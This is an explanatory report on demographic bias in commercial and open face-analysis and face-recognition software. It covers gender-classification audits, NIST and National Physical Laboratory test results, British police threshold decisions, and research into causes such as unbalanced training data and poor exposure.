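Amazon's improvement is harder to credit to the audits. Amazon says it released a major update in November 2018, two months before the follow-up audit named the company. It was already under pressure because the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had published a critical test of its face-matching software that summer.

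Microsoft and Amazon had nearly closed the gap in guessing gender, the task that auditors had publicised, but large gaps remained in guessing age. Raji and colleagues also had the products guess each celebrity's age and counted a guess as correct if it was within eight years. Microsoft's product was 29.5 percentage points less accurate on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned women, and Amazon's was 29.1 points less accurate on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

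### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the follow-up audit as soon as it came out. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, called the research misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He objected first that gender classification, a form of "facial analysis", and face recognition are separate features with different training data and underlying technology, so errors in one can't be used to judge the other. In *Note to Press* (2019), ITIF, a Washington think tank, made the same complaint about the press coverage and said the two were as different as "apple trees and apple sauce".

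About two dozen researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, replied in an open letter. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, they argued that the two technologies are closely related and that developers can use face-recognition data to train classifiers, so bias in one is a reason to worry about the other. Buolamwini added that police can use gender classification to narrow a search.

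A 31% error rate in guessing the gender of darker-skinned women does not show how often the same company's software will match them to the wrong person, or whether it will do so more often than for other people. But the result did give people a reason to ask for figures on matching for each group, which Amazon's reply did not provide. Wood reported that a search of parliamentary photos against a million other images had produced no false matches at a confidence threshold of 99%. He did not say how many correct matches the system missed at that threshold.

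Wood also objected that the researchers had used an outdated version and had not stated their confidence threshold. Amazon had tested its latest version on 12,000 photos, 1,000 of men and 1,000 of women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. Buolamwini wrote in response that customers sometimes keep using old versions and that many leave the default settings unchanged, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. She added that a wrong answer can have a high confidence score, and that Amazon had published too little about its test photos for outsiders to judge the result.

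The audit was right about the version of Amazon's product it tested in August 2018, and Amazon was probably right that the version updated in November was much better. The celebrity test of October 2019 is consistent with that improvement.

The threshold matters less for this audit than Wood implied. Amazon recommended a 99% threshold for police use of face matching, but the auditors were classifying gender and took the answer that the product rated more likely. Even for matching, some customers ignored the advice. A spokesperson for the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Amazon's software, told the news site Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold."

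### Portraits and skin types as test material

Official portraits differ from typical photos because the politicians face the camera in good light with neutral or smiling expressions, and hardly any of them are teenagers. Buolamwini and Gebru call the collection deliberately optimistic and expected higher error rates on everyday pictures. That is likely for blurred or badly lit photos, but less certain for differences in age, hairstyle and clothing, which might make gender easier or harder for a program to guess. Almost all the darker-skinned women in the collection were African politicians, so the exact rates may not hold for Black women in Brazil or the United States.

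Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type rather than race because people who identify as Black have a wide range of skin colours, and because racial categories differ between countries and change over time. A test made up of lighter-skinned Black people could miss a problem that affects darker-skinned ones. But the Fitzpatrick scale of skin types divides darker skin only coarsely, because three of its six types can describe people whom others see as white.

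As a result, the audit supports a claim about darker-skinned women more directly than one about Black women. The two groups overlap heavily in this collection because many of the darker-skinned women came from African parliaments. They would overlap less in a collection with many South Asian women, whose skin can also fall into types IV to VI. The audit does not establish that skin colour itself caused the programs' errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training photos.

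### Whether software should guess gender at all

A classifier with equal error rates would still sort everyone into two categories by appearance. The companies in the 2018 audit did not explain whether "male" and "female" referred to sex or gender identity. Buolamwini and Gebru call this binary view of gender reductionist, although they had to use it to test the products. The politicians did not state their gender for the audit, so the audit's "correct" answers depended partly on how other people saw them.

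A transgender person's appearance may suggest a gender other than their own. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites a 2019 study by Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues, which found that commercial services did consistently worse on transgender people. The services could not classify non-binary people correctly because they had no label for non-binary genders. More training photos can't fix this while a program has only two labels.

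A footnote to Buolamwini's written testimony to the US Congress, in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)* (2019), describes harms ranging from a public advertisement that misgenders the person in front of it to a system that refuses someone entry to a toilet. The testimony also shows a Microsoft program describing Michelle Obama as a "young man". *Fairness Without Labels* (2025) notes that such a mistake can be more insulting when it comes from a computer, because people tend to think of computers as objective.

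Raji and colleagues argue that gender classification can do harm even when it is correct, for instance by reinforcing stereotypes. On this view, an audit that pushes companies to close the error gap may make a harmful product look respectable. But gender classification can also have legitimate uses. A researcher measuring how often women appear on television, for example, might accept a small error rate to avoid labelling thousands of hours of footage by hand.

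Some large companies have since given up the feature. Google removed the labels "man" and "woman" from its Cloud Vision service in 2020, saying that a person's appearance does not reveal their gender. IBM left the general face-recognition market the same year. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire gender and age guessing from its Face service, although its product had come closest to equal accuracy in guessing gender in the 2018 retest. Its reasons included the risk of stereotyping and discrimination, which better accuracy would not remove.

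### Open models in 2026

The 2018 error rates describe products that their makers have long since replaced or withdrawn. Researchers still cite these rates as evidence about gender classifiers in general, as *Fairness through Feedback* does. The celebrity test is seven years old, so its near-perfect scores for Microsoft and Amazon don't show how accurate commercial software is in 2026 either.

Anyone can still download free programs that guess gender, and some do very badly. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three of them, InsightFace, DeepFace and FairFace, on faces made by two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. On plain portraits of Black women, InsightFace was right 39.5% of the time with the older version's pictures and 58.5% with the newer version's. DeepFace scored 32.5% and 58.5%. Both programs did worse on Black women than on any other group of women, and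 with the older version's pictures they did worse than random guessing.

Artificial faces are an imperfect test because the people pictured don't exist and so have no actual gender. The "correct" answer is the gender the researchers requested from the image generator. If they requested a Black woman and the generator produced a face that most people would take for a man's, a classifier that answered "man" would be marked wrong. But FairFace, whose makers trained it on photos balanced by race, gender and age, was right at least 95.5% of the time for women of every race in the same test. The pictures must therefore have contained enough information for a program to give the expected answer, so most of the errors came from InsightFace and DeepFace rather than from the pictures.

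The wording of the request also affected the results. Across women of all races, InsightFace labelled 32.8% of the faces female when the researchers asked for "unintelligent" women and 76.2% when they asked for "intelligent" women. For DeepFace, the corresponding figures were 18.5% and 64.0%. Both programs evidently relied on features that the generator changed along with the adjective, so a woman's chance of being labelled correctly may depend on how closely she fits a conventional image of women.

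## Wrong matches in face recognition

A face matcher can wrongly match a woman to someone the police are looking for, an error a gender classifier cannot make. Matchers make far fewer errors per comparison than the gender classifiers of 2018 did, but one search may involve millions of comparisons. The resulting false positives are more common for some groups than others, and in several tests they were most common for Black women.

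### Why one threshold gives unequal error rates

Pairs of strangers usually score below the threshold, but a few look alike enough to pass. If the network is worse at telling members of one group apart, perhaps because its training data included few of them, it places their embeddings closer together and gives strangers in that group higher scores. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a summary of the agency's tests, attributes gaps in false positives between groups to this kind of shift in scores.

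This invented example shows how much a small shift in average score matters. The scores for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10 in each of two groups, but the average is 0.10 in group A and 0.15 in group B. The table gives the number of false positives per million such pairs.

| Threshold | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32 | 233 | 7 |
| 0.60 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 12 |

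The two curves overlap heavily, and a typical pair from group B scores only slightly higher than a typical pair from group A. But the lower threshold is four standard deviations above group A's average and only three and a half above group B's. A bell curve falls so steeply at that distance that the difference of half a standard deviation makes a pair from group B about seven times as likely to score above the threshold.

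Raising the threshold to 0.60 makes wrong matches much rarer in both groups, but the ratio between their wrong-match rates grows from 7 to 12. The stricter threshold would therefore look less fair to someone who considered only the ratio.

False negatives depend on a different curve, the scores for two photos of the same person. If these scores average 0.80 in both groups with the same spread, a threshold of 0.50 misses about 1.3 in every 1,000 such pairs in each group. A system can therefore have a large gap between groups in false positives and none in false negatives. Raising the threshold to 0.55 for everyone would bring group B's false positives down to 32 per million, but misses would rise to about 6 in 1,000 in both groups.

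Even these low rates can produce many false positives when a search compares one face with a whole gallery. In an example from NIST, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software confuses one pair of women in 100,000 and one pair of men in 10 million, and never confuses a woman with a man. If police run 1,000 searches for women who are not in the gallery and 1,000 for men who are not, they can expect roughly 200 false positives for the women and 8 for the men, although women make up only a fifth of the gallery. These estimates come from multiplying the error rate by the number of comparisons, which does not work for some search systems because they adjust their scores or skip most of the comparisons.

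### The ACLU's test on members of Congress

The importance of the threshold became public in 2018, when the ACLU used Amazon's matching software, Rekognition, to compare members of Congress with a gallery of mugshots. The software matched 28 members to other people's mugshots, and a disproportionate number of the 28 were people of color, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Amazon objected that the ACLU had left the confidence threshold at its default of 80%. The company said this setting was suitable for finding celebrities on social media, but that its documentation recommended 99% for law enforcement. It also suggested that the ACLU's gallery might have contained disproportionately many people of color, which would have given members of Congress of color more chances of a false match. The ACLU replied that software with an inaccurate default setting and too little guidance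 was dangerous in itself.

Amazon was right that a stricter threshold would have removed many of the false matches, but its advice couldn't protect anyone if police ignored it, as the sheriff's office in Washington County did. The objection about the gallery is also sound in principle, because the test can't separate the software's contribution to the racial gap from the gallery's. The test does show that the default setting produced false matches, but the count of 28 doesn't give a false-match rate for Black women.

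### NIST's comparisons of pairs of faces

NIST has measured demographic gaps in hundreds of matchers since 2019. Developers send in their software, and NIST runs it on government photos that the developers can't see, which makes it hard for them to tune a product to the test.

To measure false positives, NIST compares more than a billion pairs of high-quality portraits of different people. The people in each pair share the same sex, age group and region of birth, which makes the test harder than pairing strangers at random. For each matcher, NIST sets one threshold that gives three false positives per 100,000 comparisons overall, then calculates the rate in each of 50 groups (five regions by five age bands by two sexes). To measure false negatives, it compares more than a million pairs of photos of the same person, one a good portrait and the other a poorer picture from an airport immigration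 desk.

NIST uses country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity because it has no more detailed records. It chose countries with little recent migration from other continents, which excludes places such as the United States and Britain. Its results for women born in Ghana or Nigeria are therefore only indirect evidence about Black women in Detroit or London.

The gaps between groups in false negative rates are fairly small and depend strongly on photo quality. The gaps in false positive rates are much larger, and in 2019 NIST found them in many, but not all, of the algorithms it tested. The Federation of American Scientists averaged results for the ten best-performing algorithms as of March 2025. Their average false positive rate was about 23 times as high for people born in West Africa as for people born in Eastern Europe, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people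 over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35.

The most extreme figure comes from the top-performing algorithm. It wrongly matched about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, but only about one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men between 35 and 50, a 358-fold gap before rounding. Multiplying the three average ratios gives about 300, so a figure of roughly this size would be expected when comparing the groups at opposite extremes. The same rough method gives about a hundredfold gap between West African women and Eastern European men of the same age.

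More recent results show the same pattern. In June 2026, Grother presented results in which one algorithm falsely matched about one in 24,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 20 to 35, and one in 1,550 pairs of West African men of the same age. Another NIST chart for the same algorithm and threshold shows a rate of about one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the ranking of the best matchers had changed but the disparities remained.

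Better accuracy does not necessarily reduce the ratios. The Federation of American Scientists tracked successive versions of software from eight leading companies. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing narrowed the gaps by region, sex and age, while SenseTime's gaps widened and the other four companies had mixed results.

### NIST's searches of a gallery

NIST also tests searches of a gallery of about 350,000 people photographed at border crossings. The photos used to search the gallery, called probes, are better quality and were taken at application offices. They show about 650,000 people, some of whom are in the gallery.

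In examples that NIST highlights, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. But the gallery holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. To estimate the underlying error rate, NIST divides each group's FPIR by its number of people in the gallery. This lowers the ratio for East Asian women to about 60 and raises the ratio for West African women to about 50. West African women had a lower FPIR than East Asian women largely because the gallery held fewer people with whom the software could confuse them.

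Some software does much better, and NIST gives an example in which no group's FPIR is more than three times that of Eastern European women. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, published by the Security Industry Association, a trade body, stresses that the 2019 report had already named six suppliers of search software with "undetectable" differences in false positives. These results are good evidence that large gaps are not inevitable, but they do not help someone whose local police bought a different product. NIST advises buyers to know their own algorithm.

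### How large are the gaps in practice?

The Federation of American Scientists describes several weaknesses in NIST's ratios. The narrowest groups, such as West African women over 65, have the least data, so their ratios are the least certain. Cameras and lighting may differ between countries. Some records may also carry the wrong name, so that two photos of one woman appear under two identities. The software would correctly match them, but the test would count the match as a false positive. If these labeling mistakes are more common in some countries' records, they inflate those countries' error rates.

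Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation that in practice the company finds a gap of about 1.5-fold between racial groups, while NIST found an average of 23-fold. Both figures could be right, because the company may use other photos, define its groups differently or measure a different error. A less strict threshold also tends to produce smaller ratios, as in the invented example. But Klare gave his figure in a personal communication without published data, so outsiders can't check which of these explanations applies, and his company benefits if the gap looks small. NIST's figures are therefore better evidence that gaps exist, though they don't predict the exact ratio in a particular police search.

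Other critics object that NIST's photos are too good to represent real use. NIST accepts that it can't reproduce every kind of bad photo, but replies that the gaps in false positives appear even in good ones. Poor photo quality may widen or narrow these gaps, depending on the algorithm.

### The software behind Britain's Police National Database

Tests of software that police use, run on photos of volunteers, come closer to answering the question. All British police forces can search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photos taken at police stations. They run about 25,000 face searches a month, according to *Summary* (2025) by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The Home Office asked the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to test the search software, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5.

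NPL used photos of 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. They included 60 Black women, 51 Black men, 82 white women and 86 white men. Some photos were mugshot-style, while others were selfies or ordinary snapshots taken indoors and outdoors. The gallery contained about 180,000 real police photos, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Because this gallery was balanced, unlike NIST's, unequal numbers of photos in it can't explain the gaps between these groups.

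When the volunteer was in the gallery and NPL set no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. NPL then ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the gallery. At a threshold of 0.80, the FPIR was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, or 0.4, 40 and 55 searches per 1,000 with at least one false match. The figure for Black people is an average, and the rates for women and men differ widely, as this table shows in the same units.

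| Group | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 12 | 99 | 385 | 716 |
| Black men | 0 | 4 | 62 | 268 |
| Asian women | 0 | 30 | 209 | 480 |
| Asian men | 4 | 53 | 158 | 386 |
| White women | 0 | 1 | 32 | 149 |
| White men | 0 | 0 | 16 | 84 |

At 0.80, the software returned a false match in 9.9% of searches for Black women and 0.4% of those for Black men. The rate for Black women is uncertain because the test included only 60 of them. The standard error of 2.6 percentage points suggests a true rate between roughly 5% and 15%, and even 5% is far above the rate for Black men.

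The ratio between Black and white women is much less certain. It is about 100 at this threshold, but the white women's rate is only 0.1%, with a standard error just as large. The ratio also changes with the threshold, from about 5 at 0.70 to 12 at 0.75 and 100 at 0.80. This matches the invented example, where a stricter threshold reduced errors for everyone but increased the ratio. Even at 0.70, Black volunteers as a whole had 4.4 times the FPIR of white volunteers, well above Klare's figure of 1.5, though the two figures are for different companies' software.

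NPL found the lowest FPIR among people aged 42 and over, whereas NIST found more false positives among older people. The results may differ because three-quarters of the photos in NPL's gallery showed people aged 40 or younger, so older volunteers probably had fewer lookalikes of their own age to be wrongly matched with.

A threshold of 0.90 eliminated false positives in the test, but the software then found only 91.9% of the volunteers who were in the gallery, compared with 99.0% at 0.80. At 0.90, it found 98% of Asian, 91% of white and 87% of Black volunteers, and it missed Black men more often than Black women.

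### Who ends up on the list of candidates

In a police search of this kind, the people at risk of a false match are mainly those whose photos are in the database being searched. The wrong candidates usually belong to the same demographic group as the person police are trying to identify.

The number of false matches for each group therefore depends on both the software and whom the police search for. NPL estimated the results if the mix of people in the probes reflected arrest figures for England and Wales, with a threshold of 0.70. White men would make up 29% of the wrong people at the top of the list, more than any other group, and Black women 9%. NPL concludes that this mix can matter more than bias in the software.

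That is true of the totals, but the same estimate shows how much the software changes each group's share. Black women account for about 1% of arrests in the figures NPL used, and white men for 69%. Black women's share of the wrong top candidates would thus be about nine times their share of the searches, while white men's would be less than half their own share of the searches.

### The police raise the threshold, then lower it

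In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey report from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published NPL's results. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that the system was producing fewer "investigative leads". The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

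At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. The percentages don't show how many of the lost matches were correct, because a possible match may be the right person or a stranger. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. The much larger drop in real searches could mean that most of the lost candidates were strangers, or that blurred stills from security cameras gave even the right person a low score. Both probably contributed, and only following up individual cases could show how much each did.

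The police had reason to worry about lost leads, since a violent offender missed by a search could hurt more people. However, the share of searches that return a possible match is a poor measure of a search tool, because a system that returned a stranger every time would score 100%. In NPL's test, a threshold of 0.85 cut false matches for Black women from 99 to 12 per 1,000 searches and still found 97.4% of the people in the gallery. With the poorer photos that police often use, it would probably miss more suspects.

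The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use after the reversal. In its summary, the Home Office puts the chance of finding a person who is in the gallery at over 99% at the police's setting. In NPL's results, the software reached that level only at a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, which suggests that the police's setting is in that range. At 0.75, the software returned a false match in more than a third of the searches for Black women who were not in the gallery, although the Home Office describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

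The real database also holds about a hundred times as many photos as NPL's gallery did, which makes false matches more likely. Its mix of people is different, so multiplying NPL's rates by a hundred wouldn't give the real rates. The Home Office's main defence is that trained staff check every possible match and look for other evidence before acting. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the system.

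### What "no statistically significant gap" means

NPL has tested two other products on volunteers from the same recruitment, and both had settings with no statistically significant gap in false positives. Under the usual standard, which NPL applied, a gap is significant if, were the groups' true rates equal, chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A result can fall short of this standard because the true rates are equal, or because the test recorded too few errors to detect a difference.

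Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested NEC's NeoFace software, which London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used. Volunteers walked past live police cameras about 4,000 times, and the National Physical Laboratory later compared the video with a watchlist of 178,000 photos. At the default threshold of 0.60, seven volunteers triggered false matches, too few to show a statistically significant difference between groups. At 0.56, 33 volunteers did, and 22 of them were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the walks. This difference was statistically significant, and Mansfield recommended that police use 0.60 or higher where possible.

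The same study shows how arbitrary the 5% cutoff for statistical significance can be. At a setting of 0.60, the cameras recognised Black women on the watchlist 83% of the time, compared with 90% for everyone else. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 5.1% of the time, so the study classed it as not significant. At 4.9%, the gap would have been classed as significant, though the evidence would have been almost the same.

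The police summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), reported "no demographic performance variation" when officers used the software to search still photos. This was true for people who were in the gallery, because the software ranked the right person first every time. But these searches had no threshold, so a search for someone who was not in the gallery would return only wrong candidates. In Mansfield's analysis of such searches, 11 of the 17 volunteers with a wrong match scoring 0.56 or more were Black. The perfect result also came from good photos, which were generally retaken if blurred and were taken within a day or two of the gallery photos.

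The newest test is the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which used the same street videos and a watchlist of 180,000. The table shows how the amount of evidence falls as the threshold rises.

| Threshold | False alerts | Volunteers affected | FPIR for Black women | FPIR for white women | Gap between groups significant? |
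|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 | 27 | 5.02% | 0% | yes |
| 50 | 21 | 10 | 2.67% | 0% | yes |
| 55 | 7 | 3 | 0.83% | 0% | no |
| 63 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | no errors to compare |

At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the published rates imply that a single Black woman accounted for five of the seven false alerts. One volunteer is weak evidence of a gap, so NPL was right not to call the difference significant. But Black women still had the highest rate, as they did at the lower thresholds where the evidence was stronger. These results don't show that the bias disappears between 50 and 55.

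A test that finds no false alerts does not prove that the true rate is zero. If none of 60 Black women triggers a false alert, the true rate for Black women under the same conditions could still be as high as about 5%.

At high thresholds, errors become rare for everyone, which protects people whether or not the remaining errors are equally shared. With a more realistic watchlist of 18,000 photos, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) expects about one false alert per 5,700 passers-by at a threshold of 55. That would mean about seven false alerts on a busy day in Oxford Street, when some 38,000 people passed the cameras. At a threshold of 50, the expected rate for Black women is about one in 375, well above the one in 1,000 that British police guidance suggests as a limit. With 1,800 photos, the rate at the same threshold would be about one in 3,750, and NPL considers that setting equitable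 because so few people would be affected.

### The replacement software

When the Home Office published the Cognitec results in December 2025, it said it had bought a new algorithm that could run at settings "with no significant demographic variation in performance". The algorithm appears to be Idemia's. The Home Office's *Facial recognition technology tests* (2025) lists NPL reports on both Cognitec's and Idemia's algorithms, and describes Idemia's as intended for a new national face-matching service. Idemia is also one of the three companies whose gaps narrowed in all the NIST comparisons that the Federation of American Scientists traced.

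The Home Office's assurance applies only if police use one of those settings. Cognitec's software also had a setting with no false positives in NPL's test, and the police gave up their own stricter threshold after about a month. Forces objected in 2024 because they were losing leads, so how much the new software helps Black women will depend on how many correct matches it still finds in poor photos at a strict threshold.

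The Home Office planned to test the new algorithm in operation in early 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it should enter service that year. The Cognitec software was still in use in December 2025, and it is unclear whether the new algorithm has since replaced it.

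## What causes the gaps between groups, and what correcting each cause achieves

NIST and NPL measured the gaps in face matching but did not explain them. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) points out that NIST's 2019 report listed "analyze cause and effect" under the heading "what we did not do". The 2023 review describes experiments by teams at the University of Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology, who have done much of the work on causes since NIST's report. These teams rely heavily on MORPH, a collection of mugshots that includes 24,857 photos of 5,929 Black women. Its plain backgrounds and similar poses make it easier to study one factor at a time, but relying on it means that much of the evidence comes from a single set of photos.

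### Too few faces to learn from

A network learns to tell two people apart only if its training penalises it for confusing them. The Federation of American Scientists gives the extreme example of a training set with only one Black person in it. Dark skin would be enough to identify that person, so training would not teach the network the finer details that distinguish one Black face from another. The embeddings of different Black people would then lie close together, causing false matches between them.

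Real training sets are less extreme but still unbalanced. According to *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019), East Asia and India have 44% of the world's population but supplied only 8% of the data in common training sets.

The Federation of American Scientists also cites a 2011 finding that Western algorithms did better on white faces than on East Asian ones, while East Asian algorithms did the reverse. If East Asian faces were harder to tell apart, both kinds of algorithm should have done worse on them. Training data is the likely explanation, though the algorithms may have differed in other ways and are much older than today's networks.

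Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, tested the effect of the training data directly. They used BUPT-Balancedface, a set of 1.3 million celebrity photos with 7,000 people in each of four groups (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian). They trained a separate network on each group, using ArcFace, a widely used open design for face matching. Each network then judged whether pairs of new photos showed the same person, a task on which guessing is right half the time. The table shows the share of pairs each network judged correctly.

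| Training photos | African faces | Asian faces | White faces | Indian faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African only | 85.5% | 75.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| White only | 71.5% | 76.4% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Asian only | 58.6% | 71.8% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| Indian only | 61.2% | 68.5% | 73.7% | 75.8% |

The network trained only on white faces was 17.6 percentage points less accurate on African faces than on white ones. The network trained only on African faces was 3.1 points more accurate on African faces than on white ones. The two networks differed only in their training photos, which is strong evidence that training data can cause a racial gap. But the number of training photos from a group is not the only factor, because the network trained on Asian faces was worse at matching Asian faces than the networks trained on African or white faces.

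### Equal numbers do not give equal accuracy

When a group has too few faces in the training data, training on equal numbers from each group may not close the accuracy gap. Gwilliam and colleagues tested an equal mix and 88 others, each with 5,000 people and 18 photos per person. With a quarter of the people from each of four groups, the network was 80.7% accurate on white faces and 71.7% on African faces, a gap of 9 points. Raising the African share to 30% cut the gap to 6.3 points, and raising it to 40% cut it to 5.8, without lowering average accuracy across the four groups. Results for nearly identical mixes could differ by about a point, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size.

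These networks made far more errors than commercial software does, but a more recent result supports the same conclusion. In *DenseFace*, Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues (2026) found that a network trained on a racially balanced set still produced about six times as many false positives for African faces as for white ones.

Balancing the sexes in training data has not produced equal accuracy either. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes an experiment that trained a network on each of five mixes of women and men, all with the same total number of people and photos. The table shows the share of same-person pairs in MORPH that each network missed, at a threshold that allowed one false positive in 100,000 comparisons.

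| Training photos | Black women missed | Black men missed |
|---|---|---|
| Women only | 1.65% | 5.21% |
| 75% women | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| Half women, half men | 1.56% | 0.28% |
| 25% women | 1.42% | 0.22% |
| Men only | 2.12% | 0.19% |

When trained on equal numbers of women and men, the network missed Black women more than five times as often as Black men. Training on a mix with 75% women produced the smallest gap and the fewest misses for Black women, fewer than training on women alone. But that mix also led the network to miss Black men more often than any other mix that included men.

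How developers balance the training data also matters. The full training set contained 59,563 men and 22,499 women. When the researchers removed men until the numbers were equal, misses among Black women rose from 0.30% to 0.41% with the most accurate training method. With an older and much less accurate method, the same step reduced their misses from 16.8% to 15.7%. Removing photos of men can hurt women because the network learns much of what it needs to recognise women from men's faces too.

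Developers can add photos instead, and Gwilliam and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. They started with 2,500 people from each group and ten photos of each person. Adding five more photos of each person in one group nearly always raised accuracy more than adding the same number of photos of new people. Extra photos of white people helped almost as much with African faces as with white ones. A developer with few Black women in its training set could therefore improve accuracy somewhat by collecting more varied photos of the same women, although this experiment did not separate women from men.

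### What a balanced set can hide

Groups in a training set can be equal in number but differ in other ways. Gwilliam and colleagues found that Asian and Indian faces filled more of the picture in BUPT-Balancedface than in the test photos. A network trained mostly on large Asian faces may do worse on smaller ones, which could help explain the poor results of training on Asian faces alone. African and white faces were about the same size in both sets, so face size can't explain why accuracy differed between those two groups even when their numbers were equal.

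The number of photos per group also differed. BUPT-Balancedface has about 275,000 photos of Indian people and about 325,000 each of Asian and white people. *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* (2023) examined this set and two other balanced sets and found that the average brightness of their photos ranged from less than 10 to over 220, on a scale that ends at 255. Head angle varied freely too. Counting the people in each group does not show whether one group's photos are darker or more awkwardly posed than another's.

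Even the count depends on how someone assigned people to groups. The labels in BUPT-Balancedface come from celebrities' recorded nationalities and from software by Face++, whose gender classifier did badly on darker-skinned women in 2017. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues warn in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) that most race and gender labels in image collections are other people's guesses about the person pictured. Four categories also leave no obvious place for someone of mixed ancestry. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) tries to avoid this by treating ethnicity as a matter of degree.

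### Skin tone and exposure

*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes two experiments in which K. S. Krishnapriya and colleagues tested the claim, common in news reports, that face recognition gets worse as skin gets darker. Among Black men in MORPH, they compared pairs of different men whom the software rated as very similar, just above a threshold that allows one false positive in 10,000, with pairs whose scores were typical. If darker skin caused false positives, the darkest skin types should have been more common in the very similar pairs, but the two sets had almost the same mix of skin types.

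The second experiment first corrected the photos' colours, using the grey background as a reference. The result was the same, but the correction showed how unreliable skin-type labels can be. Before the correction, software rated most of 150 photos of one Black person as types I to III, the lighter half of the scale. Afterwards, it rated most of them as types III to V.

These experiments are good evidence against the simplest claim about skin colour, at least for the men in the mugshots. But the experiments included no women and hardly anyone with light skin, and the lighting was controlled. Dark skin could still matter in a badly lit street, because a camera needs to record a wider range of brightness to capture the detail in dark skin.

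To study exposure, Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, measured the brightness of the skin in each MORPH photo and found an average of 143 for Black women and 191 for white women. A face that is too dark or too bright shows less contrast between its parts, so the software has less to distinguish it from other faces. Two strangers therefore tend to look more alike when their photos are both underexposed or both overexposed.

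The researchers tested ArcFace and a commercial matcher that they could not name for licensing reasons. For each matcher, they chose the threshold that gave white men one false positive per 10,000 comparisons and applied it to everyone. This table gives false positives per 100,000 pairs of strangers. "Well exposed" means that the brightness of both photos was in the middle 70% of the whole collection.

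| Group and exposure | ArcFace | Commercial matcher |
|---|---|---|
| White men, well exposed | 10 | 10 |
| White women, well exposed | 36 | 53 |
| Black men, well exposed | 37 | 3 |
| Black women, well exposed | 327 | 26 |
| Black women, both photos underexposed | 487 | 34 |

Underexposure raised Black women's false positive rate by 49% with ArcFace and by 29% with the commercial matcher. But even when both photos were well exposed, their rate was 34 times white men's with ArcFace and 2.7 times with the commercial matcher, so exposure accounts for only a small part of the gap.

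Better lighting might not have reduced Black women's average false positive rate with ArcFace. The published rates for all combinations of brightness, weighted by the number of pairs, average about 327 per 100,000, the same as for the well-exposed pairs. Two strangers look less alike when one photo is dark and the other bright, so these pairs offset the higher rate for pairs in which both photos were dark. But a large difference in brightness also makes two photos of the same person look less alike, so better lighting should reduce missed matches.

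Wu and colleagues recommend adjusting the light for each person so that skin brightness falls between 160 and 205. In MORPH, 59% of white women's photos were in that range, compared with 28% of Black women's. A passport office or police station could make this change without changing the software, but it would not help with stills from security cameras.

Poor exposure can also put white women at a disadvantage. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) compared the similarity scores that ArcFace gave to two photos of the same woman. White women's scores were lower than Black women's, which would lead to more missed matches. In many white women's photos, overexposure had washed out part of the face. When the researchers chose 1,000 pairs from each group with almost equally bright photos, the gap in scores shrank by 46.8%. When they chose pairs with more varied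 brightness across the face, it shrank by up to 57.6%. Scores rose for both groups, but more for white women. The experiment did not measure false positives, so it doesn't show that the same selection would protect Black women from them.

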